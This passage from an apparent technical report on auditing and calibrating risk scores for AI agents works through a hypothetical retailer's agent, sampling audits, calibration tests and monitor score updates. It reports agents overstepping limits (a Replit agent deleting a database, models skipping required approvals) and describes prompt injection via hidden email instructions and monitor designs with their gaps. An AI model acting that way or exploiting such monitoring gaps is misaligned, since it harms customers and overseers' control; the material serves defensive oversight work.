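The first month's audit could not have ruled out the original estimate of 20, which falls within the audit's range. Auditing is also expensive. Reading 1,000 runs a month costs $2,000 at the $2 a run assumed earlier for a staff review. A second reviewer would bring that to $4,000, more than the $3,150 the retailer spends on its three checks.

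**Oversampling** finds more violations for the same money. The auditor reads a larger share of the runs that score as risky, then gives each violation a weight equal to the number of runs of that kind divided by the number read. Suppose 80% of identity violations occur in the quarter of runs in which somebody asks to change account details. The retailer could divide the 3,000 readings like this:

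| Kind of run | Runs in three months | Runs read | Weight | Violations found | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to change an account | 7,500 | 2,000 | 3.75 | 32 | 120 |
| All others | 22,500 | 1,000 | 22.5 | 1 | 22.5 |

The weighted total is 142.5 violations in 30,000 runs, or 47.5 per 10,000, which is close to the true rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 33 violations in 3,000 runs, or 110 per 10,000. The retailer now has 33 violations to study instead of the 15 or so it would have found with simple random sampling, but its estimate of the rate is only slightly more precise than simple random sampling would have given. Each violation found among the other runs counts as 22.5, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 7.5 per 10,000.

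Oversampling for one rule also makes the audit less informative about others. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is about 1,700 here. The agent probably breaks a rule such as tone equally often in both kinds of run, so for that rule, reading these 3,000 runs gives the retailer about as much information as reading 1,700 chosen with equal probability.

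Existing audits use similar designs. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) checked an automatic scorer by reviewing all of one model's outputs that the scorer had flagged, the 15 next most suspicious, and a random 20 of the remaining 61, with each of those 20 weighted 3.05 to represent all 61. Dobi and colleagues use risk scores to choose a daily sample, but set a minimum weight so that even content with a very low score can be chosen. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which checks records of model training, divides its budget between the most unusual records and a random draw from the rest. The random draw may still find violations if the scores are poor at picking them out.

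**Two reviewers** should read each run separately, without seeing its scores or any flags, which could influence them. *HALO* (2026), for example, had two people review each of 400 test scenarios and reported their individual votes as well as the final decisions. To save money, the retailer could later have the second reviewer read only the runs that the first one marked and a random tenth of the others.

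The percentage of runs on which reviewers agree is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each mark 15 of the 3,000 runs as identity violations, with 12 in common. They agree on 2,994 runs, or 99.8%, but someone who marked nothing would have agreed with either of them on 99.5%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.80. The reviewers then discuss the six disputed runs and confirm three as violations, which brings the total to 15. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) also settled ambiguous cases by group discussion in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*.

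**A language model** can read many more runs than people can, but its false alarms can swamp a rare violation. Pinterest uses one to label its daily samples, and Dobi and colleagues, who work there, report that this cut costs by more than 90%. A standard correction for the model's errors is

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose the retailer's identity judge catches 70% of violations and flags 2% of harmless runs. If 0.5% of runs are violations, the judge will flag 2.34% of all runs, and the formula will give the correct rate of 0.5%. But if the retailer put the false alarm rate at 2.1%, the formula would give 0.35%, and at 2.3% it would give 0.06%. The retailer would need to know the false alarm rate very precisely, so human readers are the safer choice for this rule.

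An audit's result applies only to the set of runs from which the sample was drawn. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes audits with simulated users, points out that a larger sample makes an estimate more precise but does not extend it to other conditions. The retailer can use its 3,000 runs to draw conclusions about this agent, with these customers, over these three months, but it needs a new audit if it changes the model. The sample also has to include runs that crashed or that customers abandoned, because these may be more likely to contain violations.

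### When an audit finds nothing

The auditors find no deleted records in the 3,000 runs. The retailer has removed the agent's deletion tool, but the agent could still erase a record by blanking its fields with the tool for changing account details. To work out how often this could be happening, suppose each run has a probability p of a deletion. The chance that n independent runs are all free of deletions is

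(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the rule of three, the source of the 3/n limit given earlier for test runs. For 3,000 runs, it gives a limit of 10 per 10,000, ten times the retailer's estimate of 1 per 10,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications in a series of operations, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They give it for samples of more than 30.

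The limit is higher if reviewers miss some violations. Reviewers who notice a share s of violations can rule out rates above about 3 ÷ (n × s). Mohl and colleagues assumed that people notice 80%, and calculated that it would take about 75 clean runs to rule out a rate of 5%. For an automatic scanner that notices 50%, they calculated about 120. If the retailer's reviewers noticed 80% of deletions, the limit for its audit would be 12.5 per 10,000.

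Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using an upper limit like this one as a cautious estimate can backfire in later decisions. At 10 deletions per 10,000 runs and $5,000 each, the retailer's expected loss would be $50,000 a month, which would rank deletion above customer data because of an audit that found no deletions. The retailer should keep its estimate of 1 and record 10 as the top of the range.

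Code can narrow the range with much less work than people can. If a program searches all 30,000 runs from the three months for blanked records and finds none, the limit falls to 1 per 10,000. A code search won't work for the customer data rule, because somebody has to understand the emails. The customer data check will probably miss about one violation in three months, and an audit of one run in ten would probably not include it. To measure that check's catch rate, the retailer would do better to plant violations and count how many the check catches.

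### Finding behaviours that nobody listed

A person reading a whole run can notice problems that a monitor isn't designed to find. Reviewers should therefore start with an open question, such as whether the agent did anything the customer or the retailer would object to, and only then check the run against the five rules.

Suppose that in six of the 3,000 runs, the agent wrongly told a customer that faulty goods could not be returned. This breaks none of the five rules, and customers will not complain if they believe the agent. Because the sample was random, as soon as the retailer discovers the problem it can estimate that it occurs in 20 of every 10,000 runs, with a 95% range of 7 to 44. The retailer can then add a rule against this and score it.

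An audit of this size has a 95% chance of catching at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, but only a 26% chance if the behaviour occurs in one run in 10,000. Targeted searches can find rarer problems. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners that read records of agents taking standard tests and looked for four kinds of flaw in the tests, such as giving the agent access to the answers. The scanners found real flaws in five widely used tests, including some that a random audit would probably have missed. However, the scanners also missed some cases, and their accuracy varied considerably from test to test.

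People can also search selectively. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading runs that had tool errors or came close to a step limit, and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Staff and customers will also notice problems that monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The retailer should record how it found each case and leave these cases out when it calculates rates from the random audit.

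### Public incident data

An organisation with a new agent has no incidents of its own, so it may look for evidence in public records. The main sources in late 2026 were these databases and reporting laws:

| Source | What it covers | Where reports come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | News and public submissions |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harm involving AI, and hazards that could lead to it | News |
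| AIAAIC Repository | Public events that caused or could cause harm | Includes public submissions |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk systems, within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control of an advanced model that causes death or injury | Developers of those models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
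| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as California's law | Developers of advanced models |

The reporting laws are new. Pustozerova and colleagues say that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Matias and Zhang argue that the New York law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that reports will be unreliable until there are standards for them.

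Most of the retailer's violations would never appear in these sources. A refund paid by mistake is not a serious incident under any of the three laws, and newspapers are unlikely to report it. Near misses are even less likely to appear. Aviation and healthcare have formal systems for collecting them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

The databases also don't record the number of runs, so nobody can calculate incident rates from them. Suppose a database lists 40 incidents caused by one company's agent and 4 caused by another's. If the first agent completed 10 million runs and the second completed 100,000, the rates are 4 and 40 incidents per million runs. The second agent is ten times as likely to cause an incident in a given run, even though it has fewer incidents in the database. Sidhu and colleagues compare how several reporting frameworks cover dates, systems,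 causes and harm, and mention none that includes the number of runs.

Counting runs would not correct for differences in reporting. Journalists pay more attention to well-known companies, and some harms are easier to notice than others. Databases also define incidents differently, and Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Pustozerova and colleagues show a growing number of incidents involving agents. Agents may be getting more dangerous, but the number would also grow if companies used more of them or journalists covered them more often. Risk rankings that draw on incident data, such as OWASP's, are open to the same doubts.

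Public reports are more useful for adding to a list of possible failures and estimating how much harm they could do than for explaining their causes. Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public notices described the attack but left out the logs, so Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

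## Testing the scores against what happened

Risk scores can put the rules in the wrong order, which sends monitoring effort to the wrong places, or give the wrong rates, which leads an organisation to spend too much or too little overall. Scores can have one of these faults without the other. If the retailer had given each of the five rules the average rate for all five, it would have predicted the total number of violations correctly but learned nothing about which rule to watch.

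### Checking the order

A simple measure of ranking is the share of the actual loss that falls on the top-scored rules. The retailer chooses how many rules to count, ideally the number it can afford to monitor well. Suppose the agent really breaks the identity rule 50 times per 10,000 runs, as the audit suggests, and the other estimates were right:

| Rule | Predicted monthly loss | Actual monthly loss |
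|---|---|---|
| Customer data | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Identity checks | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Refunds | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Deletion | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Tone | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total | $79,500 | $109,500 |

The two rules with the highest scores account for $90,000 of the $109,500 loss, or 82%. No other pair accounts for more, and a pair chosen at random would account for 40% on average. Ranking the rules by number of violations would have put tone and refunds first, with 13% of the loss. The risk matrix ranked customer data first, with identity checks and refunds tied for second, so its top two would have covered 82% or 47% of the loss, depending on how the retailer broke the tie.

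By this measure the scores did very well, although one of them was wrong by a factor of 2.5. They put nine of the ten pairs of rules in the right order, and the only mistake was ranking identity checks second instead of first. With only five rules, this is modest evidence of skill, since a random order would do at least as well one time in 24.

"Actual loss" must mean the loss that would have occurred without the monitors. If the retailer counted only the money it lost with its three checks running, customer data would account for $8,000 of $60,500, or 13%, and its risk score, the highest of all, would look like a mistake because the retailer had acted on it. The calculation should therefore include the estimated cost of blocked violations.

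Rare and expensive violations also make the measure unstable. At two a month, the retailer expects six customer data violations in three months, but chance could easily produce anything from 2 to 11. At $20,000 each, they would cost between $40,000 and $220,000, compared with about $150,000 for identity check violations over the same period. Either rule could therefore rank first in a given quarter without any change in the agent.

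### Checking the rates

The random audit found 15 identity violations where the retailer's estimate implied 6. If violations occur independently, the probability of finding exactly k is

P(k) = e⁻⁶ × 6ᵏ ÷ k!

Subtracting the total probability of 0 to 14 from 1 gives a 0.14% probability of 15 or more, the one in 700 mentioned earlier. If the estimate of 20 were right, an audit would almost never produce a result like this one, so the retailer should look for another explanation. The 0.14% is not the probability that the estimate itself is right.

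The violations may not have been independent. If a few impostors each used the same trick repeatedly, the 15 violations might amount to five separate events of three violations each. The retailer would then have expected two events and found five, and a count of five or more happens about 5% of the time when two are expected. The auditors should check whether the cases share a customer, an address or a method before anybody changes the score.

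The retailer also recorded a range for each estimate. At the top of this range, the true rate could be double the estimate, or 40 per 10,000. At that rate, the retailer would expect 12 violations in the audit and would find 15 or more about 23% of the time. The audit therefore contradicts the single figure but not the top of the range.

A calibration table makes the same comparison for every score. Suppose the audit produced these results, counting blocked attempts as violations:

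| Rule | Predicted per 10,000 runs | Expected in 3,000 runs | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Identity checks | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| Refunds | 30 | 9 | 10 |
| Deletion | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Tone | 500 | 150 | 141 |
| Total | 553 | 165.9 | 166 |

The totals match almost perfectly because a small shortfall in rudeness, which makes up most of both totals, cancels out the nine extra identity violations. Totals alone are therefore not enough to judge calibration. The results for refunds and tone are well within chance. The results for customer data and deletion are nearly uninformative, because the most likely count for each was zero. An organisation with 20 rules that are broken as rarely as the deletion rule could test them as a group, since it would expect six violations in total.

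The audit will miss some errors in the scores. If the true identity rate had been 30 per 10,000, 50% above the estimate, the retailer would have expected nine violations in the audit. It would need at least 11 to reject the estimate at the usual 5% level, and would find that many only about 29% of the time. Testing many rules also makes it more likely that a correct score will be rejected. If five scores are correct and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly rejected, the chance of rejecting at least one is about 23%. The identity result would hold under a much stricter threshold.

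The retailer should test its estimates of loss per violation separately from its estimates of how often violations happen, because the errors can cancel out. If identity violations happened 50 times a month but cost $400 each, the expected loss would be $20,000, as predicted, even though both estimates were wrong.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far probability forecasts were from what happened. Each run's error is the difference between the predicted probability of a violation and the outcome, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean run. The score is the average of the squared errors across runs. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

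The retailer gave every run a 0.2% probability of an identity violation. In the audit, 15 runs had one and 2,985 did not, so the score is

(15 × 0.998² + 2,985 × 0.002²) ÷ 3,000 = 0.004984.

A forecast of 0.5%, which matches the audit, would have scored 0.004975. The difference is tiny, because when every run gets the same probability the Brier score has two parts:

observed rate × (1 − observed rate) + (stated rate − observed rate)².

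The first part is 0.004975 and does not depend on the forecast. The second is 0.003², or 0.000009, and is the only penalty for getting the rate wrong. A retailer that predicted no violations would score 0.005, hardly worse than the 0.004975 it would score by getting the rate exactly right.

When violations are rare, the Brier score is a poor way to check a single rate, and a low score proves very little. The logarithmic score is stricter. It depends on the probability forecast for what actually happened, so a forecast of "never" gets an infinite penalty if it turns out wrong. By that standard, the audit's results are more than 100 times as probable under a rate of 0.5% as under 0.2%, although the comparison favors 0.5% because that rate comes from the same audit.

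The Brier score is more useful for a monitor that gives different probabilities to different actions, particularly among flagged runs, where violations are more common. The retailer could use it to compare two versions of its identity judge on the same reviewed cases.

### Severity scores and observed attacks on software

People in software security have long compared risk scores with what later happened. Many organisations have used CVSS, the severity scale that AIVSS builds on, to decide which flaws to fix first, as though attackers would exploit the severe ones.

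Allodi and Massacci (2014) tested that assumption in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*. The case-control design, which comes from medicine, let them compare flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that attackers had not. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was equivalent to picking flaws at random. A published demonstration of an attack was a better guide, and the sale of an exploit on the black market was better still.

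The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) learns from attacks instead. It comes from FIRST, an association of security response teams that also maintains CVSS, and it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 flaws, of which attackers exploited 3,852 during a month in late 2023:

| Which flaws to fix | Number to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share of fixes that went to exploited flaws | Share of exploited flaws fixed |
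|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |

If flaws had been picked at random, 2.8% of those fixed would have been exploited ones, so picking flaws with a high CVSS score was slightly better than chance on these figures. Using EPSS took less than a twentieth of the work, but at this threshold it missed 1,417 exploited flaws, about twice as many as CVSS did. An organisation that could not tolerate those misses would have to lower the threshold and fix more flaws.

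The table describes the third version of EPSS. Its developers, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), reported in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* that it was 82% better than earlier versions at picking out exploited flaws. FIRST replaced it with a fourth version in March 2025.

CVSS's poor record shows that severity alone is a weak guide to where trouble will occur. Expected loss would not necessarily fail too, because the retailer's scores include a rate, whereas CVSS measures severity and was not designed to forecast how often anything will happen.

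Repeating EPSS's success with agents would be difficult. A software flaw has the same identifier everywhere, so security companies can pool what they observe, and thousands of exploited flaws a month give EPSS plenty of data to learn from. The retailer's refund rule exists in only one agent, and the retailer's audit found just 15 identity violations in three months. A flaw also stays the same until somebody fixes it, while a new model or new instructions can suddenly change how an agent behaves. Many agent violations involve no attacker, so there may be no trade in exploits to watch. EPSS also predicts only whether anyone will exploit a flaw, not how often or how much damage this would do to a particular organisation.

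EPSS is trained on attacks that sensors recognise, so, like an incident log, it can underrate flaws that nobody is looking for.

### Rules with no violations

A score for a rule that never registers a violation is hard to judge, because the agent may have kept the rule or may never have had a chance to break it. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, provide examples of both. They took 200 real incidents from a financial company's security team and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 draft a response to each. Each model did this once with the company's rules in its instructions and once without, producing 800 plans. A program then checked the plans against four rules:

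| Rule | Violations |
|---|---|
| Isolate a computer that shows signs of a "reverse shell", which gives an attacker remote control | 0 |
| Collect evidence before restoring a computer | 0 |
| Get approval before restoring a computer | 431 |
| Get approval before isolating a computer | 35 |

One of the four rules accounted for 92% of the violations. All four had the same severity label, so the study had no ranking to test, but it shows how poorly giving each rule equal attention could match how the violations were distributed.

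The two zeros mean different things. None of the 200 incidents contained the signs of a reverse shell that the first rule looks for, so no plan could have broken it, and the result is not evidence about the models. Barbieri and colleagues also describe the evidence rule as inactive, because no plan restored a computer before collecting evidence. But the models proposed restoring a computer 431 times, so they could have broken that rule and apparently never did. The rule of three would put the violation rate below 0.7%, but the four plans for each incident are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 431 independent proposals would provide.

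Barbieri and colleagues applied a wider set of 18 candidate rules to the same incidents to see whether other kinds of rule could fire, and 17 did. This shows that the checking program works on those rules, but not how often the models would break them.

The program counted 466 violations, which were actions with no approval in the record. The record never included an approval for restoring a computer, so 431 of the violations are simply the times the models suggested doing so. The company may have had approvals that the published data left out. The other 35 violations were for isolating a computer. The analysts had done this in 191 of the incidents, and the researchers counted those actions as approved. The 35 violations seem to come from the 36 plans for the remaining nine incidents, which had four plans each. Counting the analysts' actions as approved also partly explains why the analysts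 themselves had no violations.

Even so, the study shows that a rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another. Claude broke at least one rule in 36% of plans when its instructions left out the rules and in 87% when they included them. The same change lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 54% to 47%. A score perfectly calibrated for Claude without the rules would have become badly wrong once they were added, although most people would expect that change to make Claude safer. The results were stable when nothing changed, with between 422 and 435 violations of the rule on restoring computers in each of three repeats.

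The study covers plans for a person to review, not actions by a working agent, and the researchers chose the incidents for variety. The rates therefore do not measure how often security agents break rules in practice.

### Expert votes and recorded incidents

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in software built on language models. Earlier editions relied on expert judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) tested the experts' views against thousands of real incidents and used the evidence to adjust the ranking, according to Steve Wilson, the list's founder.

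ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers found that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to sort. OWASP's announcement does not give the weights. The security vendor Invicti, which quotes the full document in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), reports that the vote counted for three-quarters and the incidents for one-quarter.

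The two sources disagreed most about these risks:

| Risk | Experts' vote | Incidents | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

They agreed much better on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means that an application has more power to act than it needs.

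Invicti reports that OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, and the retailer has to count blocked refunds for the same reason. But the same explanation could be given for any risk that experts rank too high. To test it, OWASP would need to know how many attacks defenders blocked, or how often attacks succeed against applications without defences. The number could also be small because vulnerability databases list flaws in products, and an instruction hidden in one company's support ticket may not count as one.

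The weights do not fully explain the final order either. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the two rankings. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents, would have scored at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

and a risk that came second in both would have scored 2 and overtaken it. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or used its judgement at the end.

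The comparison tests only the order of broad categories. Like other public incident data, the collection cannot show whether an estimated rate was right. OWASP also did not set the 75% and 25% weights by testing which source predicts better. It could do so in future by checking how well this year's vote and this year's incidents each predict next year's incidents, preferably using a database that also includes blocked attacks.

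### How far anyone has tested scores for agents

A proper test of an agent's a priori risk score would record the score before launch and compare it with what the agent does afterwards. Two schemes described earlier still need this evidence, according to their designers.

Kaptein and colleagues say that testing whether their scores work as probabilities requires records of runs with the real violations marked, and that not enough of these records exist yet. An organisation would need the same data to set thresholds that keep it within a risk budget. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration "the central open problem" and describe their framework as a useful approximation until somebody solves it.

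Quadri says that KYA's weights come from published guidance, expert judgement and the company's own attack tests, and that nobody has calibrated them against incidents. He tried the score on one public case, in which an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a database in July 2025. Quadri reconstructed the agent from published accounts as one that could run code, write files and alter the database, and that needed no approval for destructive actions. It scored 91 out of 100 on KYA, in the "critical" band that starts at 85.

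Quadri calls this "one data point, not a calibration study", and he does not claim that KYA would have prevented the deletion. A reviewer would still have had to reject the command. The reconstruction also benefits from hindsight, since accident reports naturally focus on the features that made the accident possible. More importantly, the test includes no agents that operated without such an accident. If most coding agents with similar permissions also score above 85 and never destroy anything, a critical score does little to identify the dangerous ones.

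Allodi and Massacci's method could be adapted into a better test. Researchers could collect agents that caused incidents, match each with several that did similar work without an incident, and have assessors score them all from their original designs without knowing which had caused incidents. If the agents with incidents did not score higher, the formula would be useless for ranking agents. This test would take much less work than following thousands of agents from launch, but it could not check whether stated incident rates were accurate, because the researchers would have chosen the proportion of agents with incidents.

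Testing whether higher tiers really have higher rates takes a large amount of reading. Suppose agents in the lower tier break a serious rule in 20 of every 10,000 runs, and those in the higher tier in 40. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, the number of runs to audit in each tier is about

7.85 × (0.002 + 0.004) ÷ (0.004 − 0.002)² ≈ 11,800.

At $2 a run, auditing enough runs in both tiers to detect even a twofold difference in violation rates would cost nearly $50,000 for a single rule. The runs would have to come from random audits, because agents in the higher tier are monitored more and would show more violations even if both tiers broke the rule equally often.

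Several companies could share the cost by pooling their audits, but only if they counted the same things as violations. Kaptein and colleagues point out that calibration requires this agreement, and that for many rules, what counts as a violation is a question for regulators and managers as much as for engineers. Two retailers with the same rule on customer data might disagree about whether confirming a delivery date to a customer's husband breaks it.

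## Revising the scores

When an audit contradicts a risk score, the organisation has to decide how far to move the score. Bayesian updating averages the old estimate and the new evidence, weighted by how reliable each is. This makes use of the audit without letting the score jump whenever chance produces an unusual quarter, as it would if the latest count replaced it. Somebody still has to judge how reliable the old estimate is, and to notice when the agent has changed so much that earlier evidence no longer applies.

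### Updating a violation rate

The gamma-Poisson model suits counts of violations. It assumes that violations occur independently at a steady rate, and it describes the organisation's uncertainty about that rate, λ, with a gamma distribution. This is a curve with two settings, a shape a and a rate parameter b, whose height is proportional to

λᵃ⁻¹ × e⁻ᵇᵏ, with k = λ.

If the organisation then finds n violations in t units of work, the Poisson formula multiplies this by λⁿ × e^(−tλ). The result is another gamma distribution, with shape a + n and rate parameter b + t. Its average is the revised estimate:

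revised rate = (a + n) ÷ (b + t).

The two settings work like imaginary past evidence. The retailer measures work in units of 10,000 runs, so starting its identity rule with a shape of 2 and a rate parameter of 0.1 is like having already seen 2 violations in 1,000 runs. The average is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 violations per 10,000 runs, which matches the retailer's original estimate. This starting distribution, called the prior, gives a 90% chance that the true violation rate is between about 4 and 47 per 10,000 runs. The retailer made this range wider than the 10 to 40 it first recorded, to allow for overconfidence.

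The audit found 15 violations in 3,000 runs, so the revised rate is

(2 + 15) ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 42.5 per 10,000 runs,

with a 90% range of about 27 to 61. At $1,000 per violation, the expected loss rises from $20,000 a month to $42,500, slightly above the $40,000 for customer data. The $4,000 identity check would now avoid $7.44 of losses per dollar, which passes the retailer's $5 cutoff. Even with 27 violations a month at $500 each, it would avoid about $9,500.

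The retailer may still do better with the cheaper version of the check, which covers only requests to change an account. That version costs $1,000 and would avoid $23,800. Extending it to all other runs would cost another $3,000 and avoid only $5,950 more, or $1.98 per dollar spent. The narrow check also fits the $7,000 budget, unlike the full one.

The strength of the prior affects the answer:

| What the old estimate is worth | Revised rate per 10,000 runs | Expected monthly loss | Loss avoided per dollar by the full check |
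|---|---|---|---|
| 100 runs | 49.0 | $49,000 | $8.58 |
| 1,000 runs | 42.5 | $42,500 | $7.44 |
| 3,000 runs | 35.0 | $35,000 | $6.13 |
| 10,000 runs | 26.9 | $26,900 | $4.71 |

A retailer that trusted its original range of 10 to 40 would give the old estimate the weight of about 3,000 runs. Customer data would then stay in first place, but the identity check would still pass the cutoff, as it does at any weight below 7,500 runs. The case for the check is therefore stronger than the case for the new ranking. The retailer should decide how much weight to give its old estimates before it sees the audit, because deciding afterwards would let it choose the weight that produces the result it wants.

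Clustered violations should also count for less. If the 15 violations came from five impostors who each succeeded three times, the retailer could count them as 5 events in 1,000 runs, which gives a revised rate of 35. The retailer should update the loss per violation separately, using the recorded losses. The 15 violations cost about $1,000 each on average, so that estimate stays the same.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for agents. For each class of threat, the calculation combines prior parameters with the number of events and the number of opportunities for an event to occur. The paper leaves the exact formula to whoever builds the system.

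### Borrowing evidence from similar rules

A rule with little evidence can borrow from rules that agents break for similar reasons. Suppose the retailer wants a separate rate for each kind of account change. The audit covered 750 runs with such a request and found 12 of the 15 identity violations in them, a rate of 160 per 10,000. The retailer uses this group rate as the prior for each kind of request and treats it as worth 125 runs:

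| Request | Runs audited | Violations | Rate from its own runs | Rate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the email address | 300 | 6 | 200 | 188 |
| Change the delivery address | 300 | 5 | 167 | 165 |
| Change the phone number | 100 | 1 | 100 | 133 |
| Change the payment card | 50 | 0 | 0 | 114 |

Pooling moves the last estimate most, because 50 clean runs are poor evidence that the agent always checks identity before changing a payment card. The figure of 125 runs is a choice, but with more kinds of request, a statistician could estimate it from how much their rates differ beyond chance. The four rates here differ no more than chance would explain, so the retailer could also reasonably use the group rate for all of them.

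Pooling goes wrong when the rules have little in common. The retailer's five rules average 111 violations per 10,000 runs, almost entirely because of rudeness, so the average would be far too high a starting point for deletion. Rules are better candidates for pooling if the same weakness in the agent leads it to break all of them.

### Short-term adjustments

A lasting change to a risk score affects the estimate for all future runs. A monitor may also need to react within seconds to a suspicious run, and that reaction should end once the suspicion is resolved. If the agent reads a planted support ticket, the retailer might hold all the agent's emails for an hour. The retailer should not also raise the customer data score that afternoon, because the next update will include any violation that occurred.

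KYA, the open-source scoring software, keeps a runtime score alongside its static one. Quadri lists six kinds of misbehaviour that feed into it:

- The agent calls a tool that the current user has no permission to use.
- It tries to use a tool outside its own approved list.
- It proposes an action that a policy check blocks.
- It tries to reach another organisation's data.
- Its output contains a kind of data that it may not release.
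- It produces harmful output or follows a planted instruction.

The software counts each kind over a period, by default the last 24 hours, and calculates

runtime score = the smaller of 50 and the sum of w × log₂(1 + c),

where c is the count and w is the weight for that kind of misbehaviour. It adds the result to the static score, up to a total of 100.

The logarithm stops one repeated error from dominating the score. Quadri says that an agent with one unapproved tool call and one data leak therefore looks more suspicious than an agent with ten unapproved calls. With equal weights, however, the formula gives the first agent a score of 2 and the second 3.46. The claim holds only if a leak is weighted at least about two and a half times as heavily as an unapproved call. The formula also doesn't adjust for how much work the agent did. If two agents each misbehave in 1% of their runs, one that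 completes 1,000 runs a day will score about 3.5 times as high as one that completes 100.

Exponential decay makes a score fade gradually. In QuadSentinel, Yang and colleagues' system, the threat score fades as the agent takes harmless steps, not as time passes. In KYA, a signal counts in full for 24 hours and then disappears, whatever the agent does. Unlike QuadSentinel's checks, KYA's do not use the runtime score to allow or block an action. Quadri designed KYA this way so that past misbehaviour would not block legitimate later actions, but somebody therefore has to watch the score and respond.

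*DreamGuard* (2026), a monitor that predicts the consequences of a proposed action, combines exponential decay with an average over recent steps. The average reacts faster to a sudden attack, while the decaying score retains weak evidence for longer. Suppose an agent's risk rises from 0 to 0.9 for two steps. A decaying score that keeps 80% of its old value at each step rises to 0.32, while an average over the last three steps reaches 0.6. After three harmless steps, the average is back to 0 but the decaying score is still 0.17.

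Other systems define when an adjustment ends. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026) gives each risk entry an expiry time. As risk rises, PRISM first adds a warning to what the model reads, then blocks high-risk tools, and finally stops the agent from starting other agents. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a monitor can mark an agent as "under review". A coordinator then compares the alert with other evidence and either isolates the agent or returns it to normal. This avoids restoring an agent just because time has passed, but an agent could stay under review indefinitely if nobody decides.

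An expiry date also suits lists of suspicious addresses. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) scores signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address, with a formula that reaches zero at a chosen time:

score = base score × (1 − (t ÷ τ)^(1/δ)).

Here t is the time since the last sighting, τ is the end time and δ sets the speed of the decay. With δ at 1, an address with an end time of 30 days loses half its score after 15 days. Exponential decay never reaches zero, so an organisation that uses it needs a separate rule for removing old entries.

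### Making a revision permanent

KYA makes lasting changes only with a person's approval. After staff resolve a critical incident, it identifies which risk factors the agent had and proposes higher weights for them. Quadri rules out automatic changes because a single false report could distort the scores without anybody noticing.

Organisations using KYA can raise the default weights but not lower them. This stops managers from lowering a score to avoid the work it requires, but it also biases the scores upwards. Suppose the retailer's agent attempts 30 excessive refunds per 10,000 runs, and each quarterly audit of 3,000 runs finds about nine. The highest of the year's four counts will average about 12 by chance, so a retailer that only raised its estimate would end the year near 40 per 10,000, a third too high. If every score drifts up this way, the organisation will also find it harder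 to choose between rules, because its budget does not grow with the scores.

A better safeguard is to let risk estimates rise and fall but keep firm limits separate from them. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* uses risk to rank the actions that its hard constraints allow, but never to relax those constraints. The retailer could likewise lower its risk estimate for customer data after good results but keep the cap on how many records the agent can open.

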